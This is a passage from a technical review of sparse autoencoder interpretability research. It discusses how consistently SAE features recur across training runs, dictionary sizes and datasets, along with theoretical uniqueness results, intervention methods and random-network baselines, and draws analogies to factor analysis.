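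They tested these ideas on 768-dimensional Pythia-160M activations, using 4,096 features with 40 active at a time. For activations scaled to length 1, the average squared reconstruction error was between .15 and .18, which was still too large for the theorem to guarantee near-perfect agreement. Training the dictionary to satisfy the condition more closely raised the overlap between runs from 40% to 47% when a separate search algorithm chose the active features, but lowered it from 63% to 53% when the SAE's own encoder chose them.

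### Encoders too simple to find the best code

The search algorithm and the encoder can give different codes for the same activation. Given a dictionary, the search algorithm looks for a good sparse code for each activation separately. An SAE's encoder computes every code with one fixed formula, which is much faster but less accurate. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that this loss of accuracy disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return the best code for each activation.

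O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-step encoder cannot recover all sparse codes when there are more features than coordinates and at least two features can be active together. Their theorem covers cases in which the best code is unique and a search could find it. By the usual estimate, recovering K active features out of N requires more than some constant times K ln(N/K) coordinates. For 40 active features out of 4,096, K ln(N/K) is about 185, so Pythia's 768 coordinates might suffice if the constant is small and the dictionary is good enough.

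The three directions 120 degrees apart show why one step is not enough. The SAE computes the amount of the first feature as a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. This amount should be 1 for the activations d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃, since each contains one unit of the first feature. The weighted sum therefore cannot change when the activation moves along d₂ or d₃. These two directions span the plane, so the sum must be the same for every activation, and the SAE returns 1 even when the first feature is absent. A search avoids this problem because every activation in this plane has exactly one code with no negative amounts and at most two active features.

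This does not contradict Chen and colleagues' recovery theorem, which concerns the feature directions. An SAE can learn the right directions and still return inaccurate amounts of each feature. The inaccuracy may be small in high dimensions, where directions can be nearly perpendicular.

Experiments give conflicting evidence about how much of the inconsistency between runs comes from the encoder. Nelson and colleagues generated noiseless data from a known dictionary, with the same dimensions as their Pythia test. In one comparison, the SAE's encoder selected the same active features in two runs only 49% of the time, while the search algorithm reached 91% with the same learned dictionaries. An encoder with five steps instead of one raised the overlap to over 99%. On Pythia's activations, however, the five-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but an overlap of only 38%. Nelson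 and colleagues suspect that training fails to reach the best solution in that case.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests that the problem lies in the dictionary instead. On its artificial data, SAEs performed well below search methods, even with enough coordinates to guarantee exact recovery in theory. Replacing the encoder with a search while freezing the SAE's dictionary did not close the gap, but a search method that learned its own dictionary did much better. These results are compatible if a weak encoder causes some of the error during training. The SAE fits its directions to the codes the encoder produces, so a better encoder added afterwards still has to use directions fitted to poor codes.

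O'Neill and colleagues found that more expressive encoders produced more interpretable features for GPT-2, an older language model. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) leaves open which search methods could handle the tens of millions of features researchers now extract from large models.

Whether better inference is an improvement depends on what counts as a feature. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly because they worried that stronger methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the network cannot access. Finding the best sparse code is computationally hard in general, whereas an SAE's encoder resembles the layers of the network it is applied to. In the three-direction example, no single neuron in the next layer could measure the first feature exactly either.

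This worry matters little to someone looking for hidden causes, since a more accurate estimate of the cause is better however it was obtained. It does matter for transmitted variables, because the network may never use an amount that takes a long search to extract. But a network has many neurons in each later layer, and often dozens of layers, which together can compute things that one neuron cannot. A one-step encoder may therefore miss variables that the network uses, and a powerful search may find some that it doesn't.

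## 2025 to 2026: What recurs when sparse autoencoders are trained again

Since nobody can check a dictionary against a language model's true features, researchers train the same kind of sparse autoencoder again and see which features reappear. Published results range from 30% of features reappearing to an average similarity of .80, but these figures measure different things.

### Same data, different seeds

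In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP (a layer of artificial neurons) in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

To compare two runs, Paulo and Belrose first paired up their features. They measured the similarity of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, and used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard assignment method, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. They did this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder's weights for each feature, which also form a direction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least .7. By this rule the two runs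 shared 42% of their features. The cosines clustered around one high and one low value, so many of the unshared features did not come close to counting as shared.

Seven more runs with other seeds brought the total to nine. On average, about 35% of the features in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring each time, that share would be only .58⁸, or about 1%. Features must therefore differ greatly in how often they recur, with some returning in almost every run and others in almost none. The features that were active most often tended to appear in all nine runs.

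For Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. Dictionary size seems to be part of the reason, because enlarging the dictionary also reduced the overlap on Pythia. Allowing more features to be active at once reduced it too, while longer training increased it. On GPT-2, SAEs that penalise total activation agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement on GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and SAEs with the penalty. The effect of size makes it harder to expect that a large enough dictionary will settle on the complete list of features.

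Many of the unshared features still made sense to a reader, so a single run misses features that a person would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, and scored the description from 0 to 1 by how well it separated texts that activated the feature from texts that did not. The average score was .72. Features that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but a good number of those found only once also scored well. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a score of .865. The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of .10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words.

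Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations but not a universal list of what the model uses. They attribute the differences between runs to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve). If so, some of these differences could come from runs that ended in poor solutions.

### Moving features between dictionaries

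Changing the seed tests whether a dictionary is unique. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) also asked whether dictionaries are complete (they leave nothing out) and atomic (their features do not break down into simpler ones).

To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and copied single features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A feature that improves the reconstruction adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that makes it worse duplicates information already there. Features with no counterpart above a cosine similarity of .7 mostly improved the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's average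 error was .59 higher on text containing that feature than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was .29 higher.

Leask and colleagues kept finding new features as they compared larger dictionaries, so the smaller ones were incomplete. But their method can only show what a dictionary lacks relative to a larger one, so it cannot establish whether a still larger dictionary would be complete.

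Other features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with one feature for each of three colours and three shapes has six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with one feature for each combination has nine, but a blue square activates only one. Training that rewards sparsity therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though its "blue square" feature only combines blue and square.

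They looked for such compounds by training a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one dictionary. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein was split into science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's features also resembled those of ordinary SAEs of about the same size.

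This is good evidence that directions in large dictionaries share components, but weaker evidence that those components are the real units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, and a direction can be the sum of two others without being a compound. In the earlier example with directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the middle one is the sum of the outer two, but the network might use all three for different purposes. Leask and colleagues do not claim to have found the true units, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

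### An average similarity of .80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, thought the pessimism was premature. They argued that researchers should treat consistency between runs as an essential test of an SAE, and that high consistency is achievable. In a revised version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they more modestly asked researchers to report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

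Their measure has the unwieldy name of pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries with n features each, it is

PW-MCC = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|,

where the sum runs over the pairs in a one-to-one matching of the decoder directions a and b. Using the absolute value ignores differences of sign. A PW-MCC of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical apart from order, sign and scale.

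On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 features reached a PW-MCC of about .80, higher than most of the other six types that Song and colleagues tested. For each type, they tried a range of training settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so .80 is closer to a best case than to what a researcher would get by default. Agreement was much higher for common features. The rarest group, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine of .51 with its partners, while the most common group averaged .96. A language model rated the similarity of paired features' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines below .11 averaged 1.7 and pairs above .58 averaged 8.3, so the cosine corresponds to a similarity that readers would notice.

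Artificial data let them check agreement between runs against agreement with the truth. With 16 true features in 8 dimensions and a TopK SAE of the right size, both rose together during training, and the learned directions ended with an average cosine of .97 to the true ones. The two came apart when the SAE had the wrong size:

| True features | SAE features | Average cosine with the truth | Average cosine between runs |
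|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | .95 | .77 |
| 800 | 80 | .75 | .60 |

In the first row, each run found nearly all of the 80 true features, but the runs still disagreed with each other. The SAE had room for twice as many features, so several learned features could represent the same true one, and different runs filled the extra room differently. In the second row, the SAE had room for only a tenth of the true features, and both figures fell.

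The 2025 version suggested that TopK training directly optimizes for the conditions under which a sparse dictionary is unique. The 2026 version points out that nobody can verify from real activations that the data are varied enough for those conditions to hold, and it treats the .80 as evidence only of approximate consistency.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, started by assuming that a true dictionary exists. They worked out what SAEs should find if it does, then checked whether SAEs find it.

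Their assumption is that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions out of M, with no negative amounts, and that different sparse codes give clearly different activations. They call the M features atomic. Suppose also that every combination of K atomic features occurs, with amounts that vary enough. The uniqueness theorem then concerns any rival dictionary that also describes all the activations exactly and has clearly distinct codes. The rival must be the atomic dictionary itself, with its features perhaps in another order, if it meets any one of these conditions:

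- it has M features and uses up to K at a time;
- it uses fewer than K at a time, whatever its size;
- it has fewer than M features and uses fewer than 2K at a time.

Hillar and Sommer had compared dictionaries of the same size. This theorem also rules out larger dictionaries that give sparser codes, and it implies that a smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many features on some inputs.

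In the coloured-shapes example, if every blue square contains exactly one unit of blue and one of square, the nine combinations describe the data with one active feature each, and by the theorem they are the atomic features. The theorem does not apply to the six colours and shapes only because they use exactly twice as many features at a time. If the amounts of blue and square vary separately, a single "blue square" direction can no longer describe every blue square, and the nine combinations lose the advantage of needing only one active feature each. Whether "blue square" is a compound therefore depends on how the network uses blue and square across inputs. The meta-SAE did not examine this because it was trained only on directions.

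Real SAEs are presumably much too small to hold every atomic feature. Peng and colleagues therefore also proved a "recovery principle" for small dictionaries. Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, that person then needs a second word to cancel the sidewalk, so it pays to keep the two ordinary words instead. In the theorem, a dictionary with m features, trained nearly as well as possible and with the right sparsity, recovers an atomic feature if

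frequency of the feature ≥ C × total frequency of all features beyond the m-th commonest,

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. The proof requires that no atomic feature always accompanies another, though a separate theorem covers families in which a specific feature, such as "dog", always brings a general one, such as "pet".

The guarantee covers only a small share of features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the total frequency of the features after the m-th is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the theorem covers only the first √(m/C) features. Even with C = 1, that would be 64 features out of 4,096, or 362 out of 131,072. Simulated SAEs recover many more, so the theory is better at predicting which features should recur than how many.

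Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a list of numbers. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on embeddings of 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that the features of a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. In dictionaries of 4,096 features, 73% of the features for one model and 69% for the other had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least .7 in all five larger dictionaries. When Peng and colleagues compared how strongly each feature was present across texts, rather than its direction, the figures were 60% and 66%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory requires.

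The second is that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Between pairs of five training sets, some with no texts in common, 26% to 59% of the SAEs' directions matched. Directions from principal component analysis mostly did not match, and the share that did never exceeded 15%. This comparison is some evidence that the SAEs do not agree only because similar texts have similar correlations. But the baseline is easy to beat, because principal components with nearly equal variances can rotate freely when the data change a little.

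The theory's third prediction is that a general feature that splits into narrower ones and disappears as the dictionary grows should return when the dictionary grows further. This happened with a feature for words that begin with "a". In medium-sized dictionaries, features for "ab", "ap" and "as" replaced it, and in the dictionary of 131,072 features it returned alongside them. But the feature no longer disappeared at medium sizes when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest, so tight sparsity may be the main cause of splitting. Leask and colleagues could not have separated the effect of sparsity from that of dictionary size, because their GPT-2 dictionaries used about 35 to 44 active features on average at every size. Compounds such as "Einstein" may have appeared because their larger dictionaries were not allowed enough active features.

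These results are the best evidence so far that dictionaries of different sizes have something in common, but they do not establish that atomic features exist. Peng and colleagues tested only embeddings, and name the internal activations of language models as the next step. The theory is also too hard to refute. When a feature does not recur, a defender can say that the dictionary was too small or the sparsity was wrong, much as Spearman could always ask for more suitable tests. The theory would be easier to refute if it predicted, before training, how many features should recur.

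### Unstable features in a stable region

When a feature does not return, its direction may be missing from the new dictionary, or the new dictionary may cover the same region of activation space with different directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and trained on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order. For each feature in one run, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to that feature's direction was at least .7.

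The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing unstable features did little harm, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features.

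Yet the region that one run's unstable features mainly occupied also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs, so these features were not scattered at random. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run recognised them about as well in another. The region was large, with the unstable directions effectively filling 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones.

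To test whether a shared region alone could make features unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions and twenty lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the eighty almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. This makes sense, because it is much easier to locate the plane from sums of its features than to work out which twenty directions produced those sums.

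The result closely resembles the rotation indeterminacy of the verbal and spatial tests, because the region is the same across runs but the axes differ. Different axes may lead a researcher to different interpretations, such as a feature for commas in one run and a feature for commas after names in another, even though the network's activations are the same. This is a milder problem than factor indeterminacy, in which the space itself is not fixed.

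The parallel with factor models is inexact because an SAE must keep its codes sparse and its amounts nonnegative, and most rotations would meet these requirements less well. Two runs with different axes therefore need not be equally good, whereas two rotations of a factor model are. As Gerasimov and colleagues say, their artificial example proves that the mechanism is sufficient to produce unstable features. They have not shown that it produces every unstable feature in GPT-2.

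Longer training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. Pooling features from several runs was more successful. Removing duplicates from the pool and starting a new SAE from the most reproducible features produced a more stable dictionary that reconstructed the activations about as well as a standard one.

### More training data

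Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data instead of the seed. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. Their strict test was the one that Paulo and Belrose used. Their looser test asked only whether the encoder and decoder pairings chose the same partner, however low the cosines. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google:

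| Training tokens | Penalty: same partner | Penalty: strict match | TopK variant: same partner | TopK variant: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

After 25 million tokens, the SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million, and they came close on several other tests of usefulness. An SAE can therefore work well without finding the same features, so good reconstruction is a poor reason to trust any individual feature.

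The high percentages from the looser test are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. In one published example, a feature for the word "average" is paired with a feature for mathematical formatting, although their average cosine is below .2. Both occupy position 2,782 in their dictionaries. The paired features in another example also share a position, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. If they did, two features might be paired mainly because they started as the same direction, and independent runs would agree less.

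Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features learned from part of the data approach those learned from all of it as both amounts of data grow. But the proof assumes that the best dictionary is unique and that training finds it. More data cannot make the answer unique if it wasn't already, just as testing more pupils cannot.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | Activations | Features | What counts as agreement | Result |
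|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner twice, both cosines at least .7 | 42% shared by two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | The same | 30% shared by two runs |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average decoder cosine | .80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Nearest decoder cosine at least .7 | Average feature in 75% of other runs |
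| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | 4,096 | Decoder cosine at least .7 in all larger dictionaries | About 70% |

An average cosine doesn't determine what share of features passes a threshold. If every pair had a cosine of .80, all the features would count as shared at a threshold of .7. If a third of the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the rest fell just short of .7, the average would still be about .80, but only a third of the features would count as shared. In Song and colleagues' data, 83% of pairs had a cosine above .58, so their dictionaries probably did agree more than Paulo and Belrose's. But their dictionaries were also half the size, came from a different part of the network, and had settings chosen for consistency.

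How features are paired has little effect on the count of matches. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same count when they let several features share a partner, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues when they allowed only one partner each. Requiring the encoder directions to match as well can only lower the count.

Dictionary size explains more of the difference between these results. About 73% of 4,096 features is roughly 3,000, which is only 2% of a dictionary of 131,072. A small dictionary consists largely of common features, and all the studies that looked at frequency found that common features recur more. Most features in a small dictionary could therefore recur in a large one even if two large dictionaries differ on most of theirs.

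Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than SAEs with a penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Gerasimov and colleagues agreed with Paulo and Belrose. In their tests, penalised SAEs with about 62 active features had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but explained 83% of the variance of the activations, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with 64 active features. Song and colleagues' penalised SAEs had many rarely active features with poor matches, which lowered their average. Differences in training could explain that, but nobody seems to have tested both types under both sets of conditions.

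The threshold of .7 is also lenient. A cosine of .7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so two later runs could both "recover" a feature from a first run even though their own versions of it are at right angles to each other. This follows from Guttman's formula for the minimum correlation, 2 × .7² − 1 = −.02. In the test battery, the loadings of verbal ability have a cosine of .84 with those of general ability, and the loadings of spatial ability have a cosine of .75 with those of the spatial-verbal contrast. A researcher using the threshold would report that both factors had recurred, although verbal and spatial ability describe the mind quite differently from general ability and a spatial-verbal contrast. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter threshold lowers the stable share for every type of SAE, while the ranking of the types stays the same.

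### Recurrence and reality

Repeating a method with a new seed can reveal its random errors but not the errors that all its runs share. Principal component analysis gives the same components every time it is run on the same data because its rule for choosing axes is fixed, and few people take this as evidence that each component is a separate cause. SAE training also follows rules that can produce the same features in every run. If sparsity favors a "blue square" feature, every seed may learn it, and if the SAE can use too few features at once, every run may merge the same pairs.

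Recurrence is better evidence when more has changed between the runs. Agreement across training texts counts for more than agreement across seeds, since the correlations between features differ from one set of texts to another. Agreement across networks goes further still. Peng and colleagues found that about 11,000 features, or 8%, of the largest dictionaries for their two embedding models were active on much the same texts, including one for mechanical bearings and one for tariffs. Even so, bearings and tariffs are topics in the texts. Two networks may both make the topic easy for an SAE to find without either of them using it as a unit in its own computations. (The text is not the whole explanation, since Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable features in a network with random weights.)

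A feature that does not recur in another run may still be real, as the artificial data showed both with 160 places for 80 features and with 80 places for 800. Limited space alone could produce the figures that Paulo and Belrose reported. For example, Pythia might have about 12,300 common features, which every run finds, and about 293,000 rare ones, from which each run fills its remaining 20,500 or so places at random. Two runs would then share 42% of their features, and 35% of the features in any run would appear in none of the other eight, even though every feature was real.

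This is only one possible explanation of the two percentages. They would be the same if the 293,000 were arbitrary directions that happen to help with reconstruction, and counting matches cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Failure to recur does weaken the case for a feature, especially one active often enough that other runs had ample opportunity to learn it. But if a feature is rarely active and the dictionary is crowded, its absence from one other run is very weak evidence against it.

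## 2024 to 2026: Interventions, random networks and single neurons as evidence about features

Recurrence is only one of the things researchers may mean when they call a feature real. At least four claims go by that name, and each needs its own evidence:

- *Summary*: the feature helps to describe the activations compactly. Accurate reconstruction from a few active features supports this, and so does a short description that predicts which texts activate the feature.
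- *Recurrence*: other seeds, texts or methods lead to the same feature. The evidence is repeated training, with as much as possible changed between runs.
- *Specific effect*: changing the amount of the feature changes the output in a particular way and leaves other things alone. This takes an intervention, plus a comparison with other changes of the same size.
- *Organisation*: the network's own computation is built around the feature, so that earlier layers compute it and later layers use it as a unit. To show this, researchers have to trace how the network produces and uses the feature, and rule out other variables that would describe the computation as well.

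A variable can meet some of these and fail others. The total of Thomson's 10,000 bonds summarises test scores very well and appears in every long battery, but nothing in his imaginary mind uses it. *J-Space*, an article about one method of reading language models, sets a similar standard for saying that a model represents a concept. The standard requires a way to identify the representation, and evidence that it has a causal role and that the same representation is used in different contexts.

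### Could a list of features explain a network?

Good reconstruction supports the claim that features summarise a network's activations, but people can easily go on to infer that the network is organised around those features. In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against that inference. Hewitt (2026) explains in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that Smith separated a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all features this way. Smith's "strong feature hypothesis" adds that each direction has a meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If all of this were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network.

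Smith accepted the weak hypothesis and gave several reasons to doubt the rest. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which corresponds to nothing in its input or output. Researchers who label features by the texts that activate them would struggle to interpret any such variables in a network. A network may also do something without storing a variable for it. For example, a chess program could always move its knights legally because many small heuristics combine to produce legal moves, even if the rule isn't stored anywhere. Labelling a direction "Arabic text" describes what it detects but leaves open whether the network recognises the alphabet or the grammar.

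Smith raised these as possibilities and did not measure how much of a real network's computation they cover. Smith, who worked on SAEs, also pointed out that SAEs could still be useful if these possibilities hold. They are a bigger problem for the plan to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one.

Another argument, from 2025, is that activations may reflect the structure of the data more than that of the network. Take two families of nine features each, with three from each family present in a typical input. A dictionary of the 18 separate features uses six at a time, while a dictionary of all 81 pairs uses nine, so an SAE that rewards sparsity should learn the separate features. With three colours and three shapes, one of each per input, the dictionary of pairs was sparser, with one active feature instead of two. Which dictionary is sparser depends on how many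 features of each family occur together in the data. The network might compute with pairs in the first case and with separate features in the second, and an SAE trained on one layer's activations could not detect this. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* makes the more general point that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations at all, because a dictionary has to account for everything that varies in an activation, including leftovers that no later layer uses.

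One reply is that groups of SAE features that act together can sometimes reveal how the network composes them, for instance when one feature is a special case of another, but this probably helps in only a few cases. A better reply is that researchers can also study what the later layers do with the activations.

### Changing an activation

Researchers routinely change the amount of a neural network feature and rerun the network on the same input, with everything else unchanged. A psychologist cannot raise Meg's verbal ability and retest her in the same way. The researcher stops the network at one layer, replaces the activation a with a + cd, where d is the feature's direction and c is a chosen amount, and lets the later layers continue. Any difference from the original run is due to the change. Setting a feature's amount to zero (ablation) tests whether the output depended on it, and adding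 some of it (steering) tests whether that is enough to produce an effect.

The difficulty is that almost any direction has effects. For a small change, an output y moves by about

c × (g · d),

where g is the gradient, the list of rates at which y responds to each coordinate. This is zero only if d is exactly perpendicular to g. In a layer with 512 coordinates, a random direction's overlap with g typically gives it about 4% of the largest possible effect, and a large enough c can make that noticeable. A claim about one feature therefore needs a comparison with random directions of the same length.

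Small changes are also a poor guide to the right axes. Suppose that adding d₁ makes French words more likely, adding d₂ makes legal terms more likely, and the two effects add up. Then adding (d₁ + d₂)/√2 makes both more likely, and adding (d₁ − d₂)/√2 makes French words more likely and legal terms less likely. All four interventions have predictable effects. We can prefer the first pair because each of its directions affects only one kind of word, but this argument needs outputs that have a meaning of their own, as words do. Without such outputs, we would face the same choice as between using verbal and spatial ability as factors and using general ability and the difference between the two.

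The response to larger changes may not be proportional at all. Hewitt found a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on how much of it one adds. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task. Both results conflict with Anthropic's July 2024 account of linear features, in which adding features combines their meanings and a longer vector means a more intense feature. Anthropic wrote then that it would be "back to the drawing board" if representations were not linear in this mathematical sense.

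Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so they may be combinations that the network never produces when it reads ordinary text. Hewitt sees no reason to call SAE directions more natural and challenges critics to define "natural". The experiments show only what *can* happen, and Hewitt allows that some directions may behave linearly. Even so, a steering experiment at a single strength is weak evidence that a direction stands for a particular concept.

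### Several explanations that pass the same test

Researchers can also test a hypothesis about the whole algorithm a network follows. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs and find the part of the activation that is thought to hold one of the algorithm's variables. They replace that part in the first run with its value from the second, then check whether the output is what the algorithm would give with that variable swapped. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

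In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests of this kind identify only one explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves, and labelled the neurons in each circuit with logical operations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They then started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that might implement them. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

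One neuron can have several labels, depending on the cutoff above which we count its activation as "true". Suppose its activation is 0, .4, .5 and 1.2 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. With a cutoff of .2 the neuron computes OR, with a cutoff of 1 it computes AND, and with a cutoff of .45 it copies the first input.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to four operations. These networks had only four possible inputs, which constrain an explanation very little even with some noise added, so the counts are weak evidence about language models, whose inputs are far more varied. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s also had many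 valid circuits, with 3,209 in its last layers alone.

Some of this multiplicity may be real, since a network can do the same calculation in two places. Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour. That reply is reasonable for someone who claims only a specific effect, but it does not support claims about how the network is organised, because OR and AND are different accounts of what the neuron contributes.

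Most studies look for an algorithm's variables along directions or in flat subspaces of a network's activation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible function of the activation instead, and proved that any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation leads to each possible output.

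Roughly, a function that flexible can serve as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation and assigns the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. After a swap, it selects an activation that produces the required output. The complete mark sheet screened off the test items from one another in much the same way, because it contained all the answers.

Sutter and colleagues tried this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Their nonlinear functions reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, although these models had learned nothing. The functions also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

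Interchange interventions can still be useful, since the proof does not apply when the functions have to be linear. But the test then depends on the network storing its variables linearly, and Hewitt's experiments are a reason not to take that for granted. More encouragingly, the functions needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed. It would therefore make sense to compare trained and random networks using functions of the same complexity, and measure how much better the trained network does.

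### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical comparisons without correcting for how many there were, so some came out positive by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem, because several of its methods, including SAEs, give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

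In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers (the type of network behind language models) that had never been trained on text. Some features of trained transformers clearly came from learned computation, but the usual scores, averaged over many features, often did not show whether an SAE had found such features.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the inputs to a layer are sparse combinations of directions, x = Dz, perhaps because each word has a direction of its own. A layer that multiplies them by a table of random weights W produces

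Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the amounts z are the same, so they are just as sparse. An SAE could therefore learn a feature for "tariff" from a random network. The description "the word tariff" would then perfectly separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, and earn the highest possible score. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure already in the text, as in this example, but also that they may add such structure themselves.

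An interpretability score therefore supports little beyond the summary claim unless a random network's score is reported with it. The average of .72 that Paulo and Belrose reported for Pythia would mean more if we knew what the same procedure gives with random weights. Stability across seeds may distinguish trained networks from random ones better, since Gerasimov and colleagues' random network had far fewer stable features.

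### Why neurons have fixed axes

Rather than learning a dictionary, researchers can study the network's own neurons. Whether that makes sense depends on where in the network they look. A transformer keeps a running total for each token, the *residual stream* r, and its layers read from this total and add to it. In an MLP layer,

h = σ(W_in r),  r_new = r + W_out h,

where h holds the activations of the neurons and σ is a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, that acts on each neuron separately.

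The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Choose any rotation H, and replace r by Hr, W_in by W_inH′ and W_out by HW_out. Since H′H is the identity, W_inH′Hr = W_in r, so every neuron has the same activation as before. If we adjust the other parts of the network to match, the output is the same too. This is the rotation indeterminacy of the factor model, and it suggests that single coordinates of the residual stream should have no special meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that they were no more interpretable than random directions. (Training can still favour some coordinates a little, because common training methods adjust each weight separately.)

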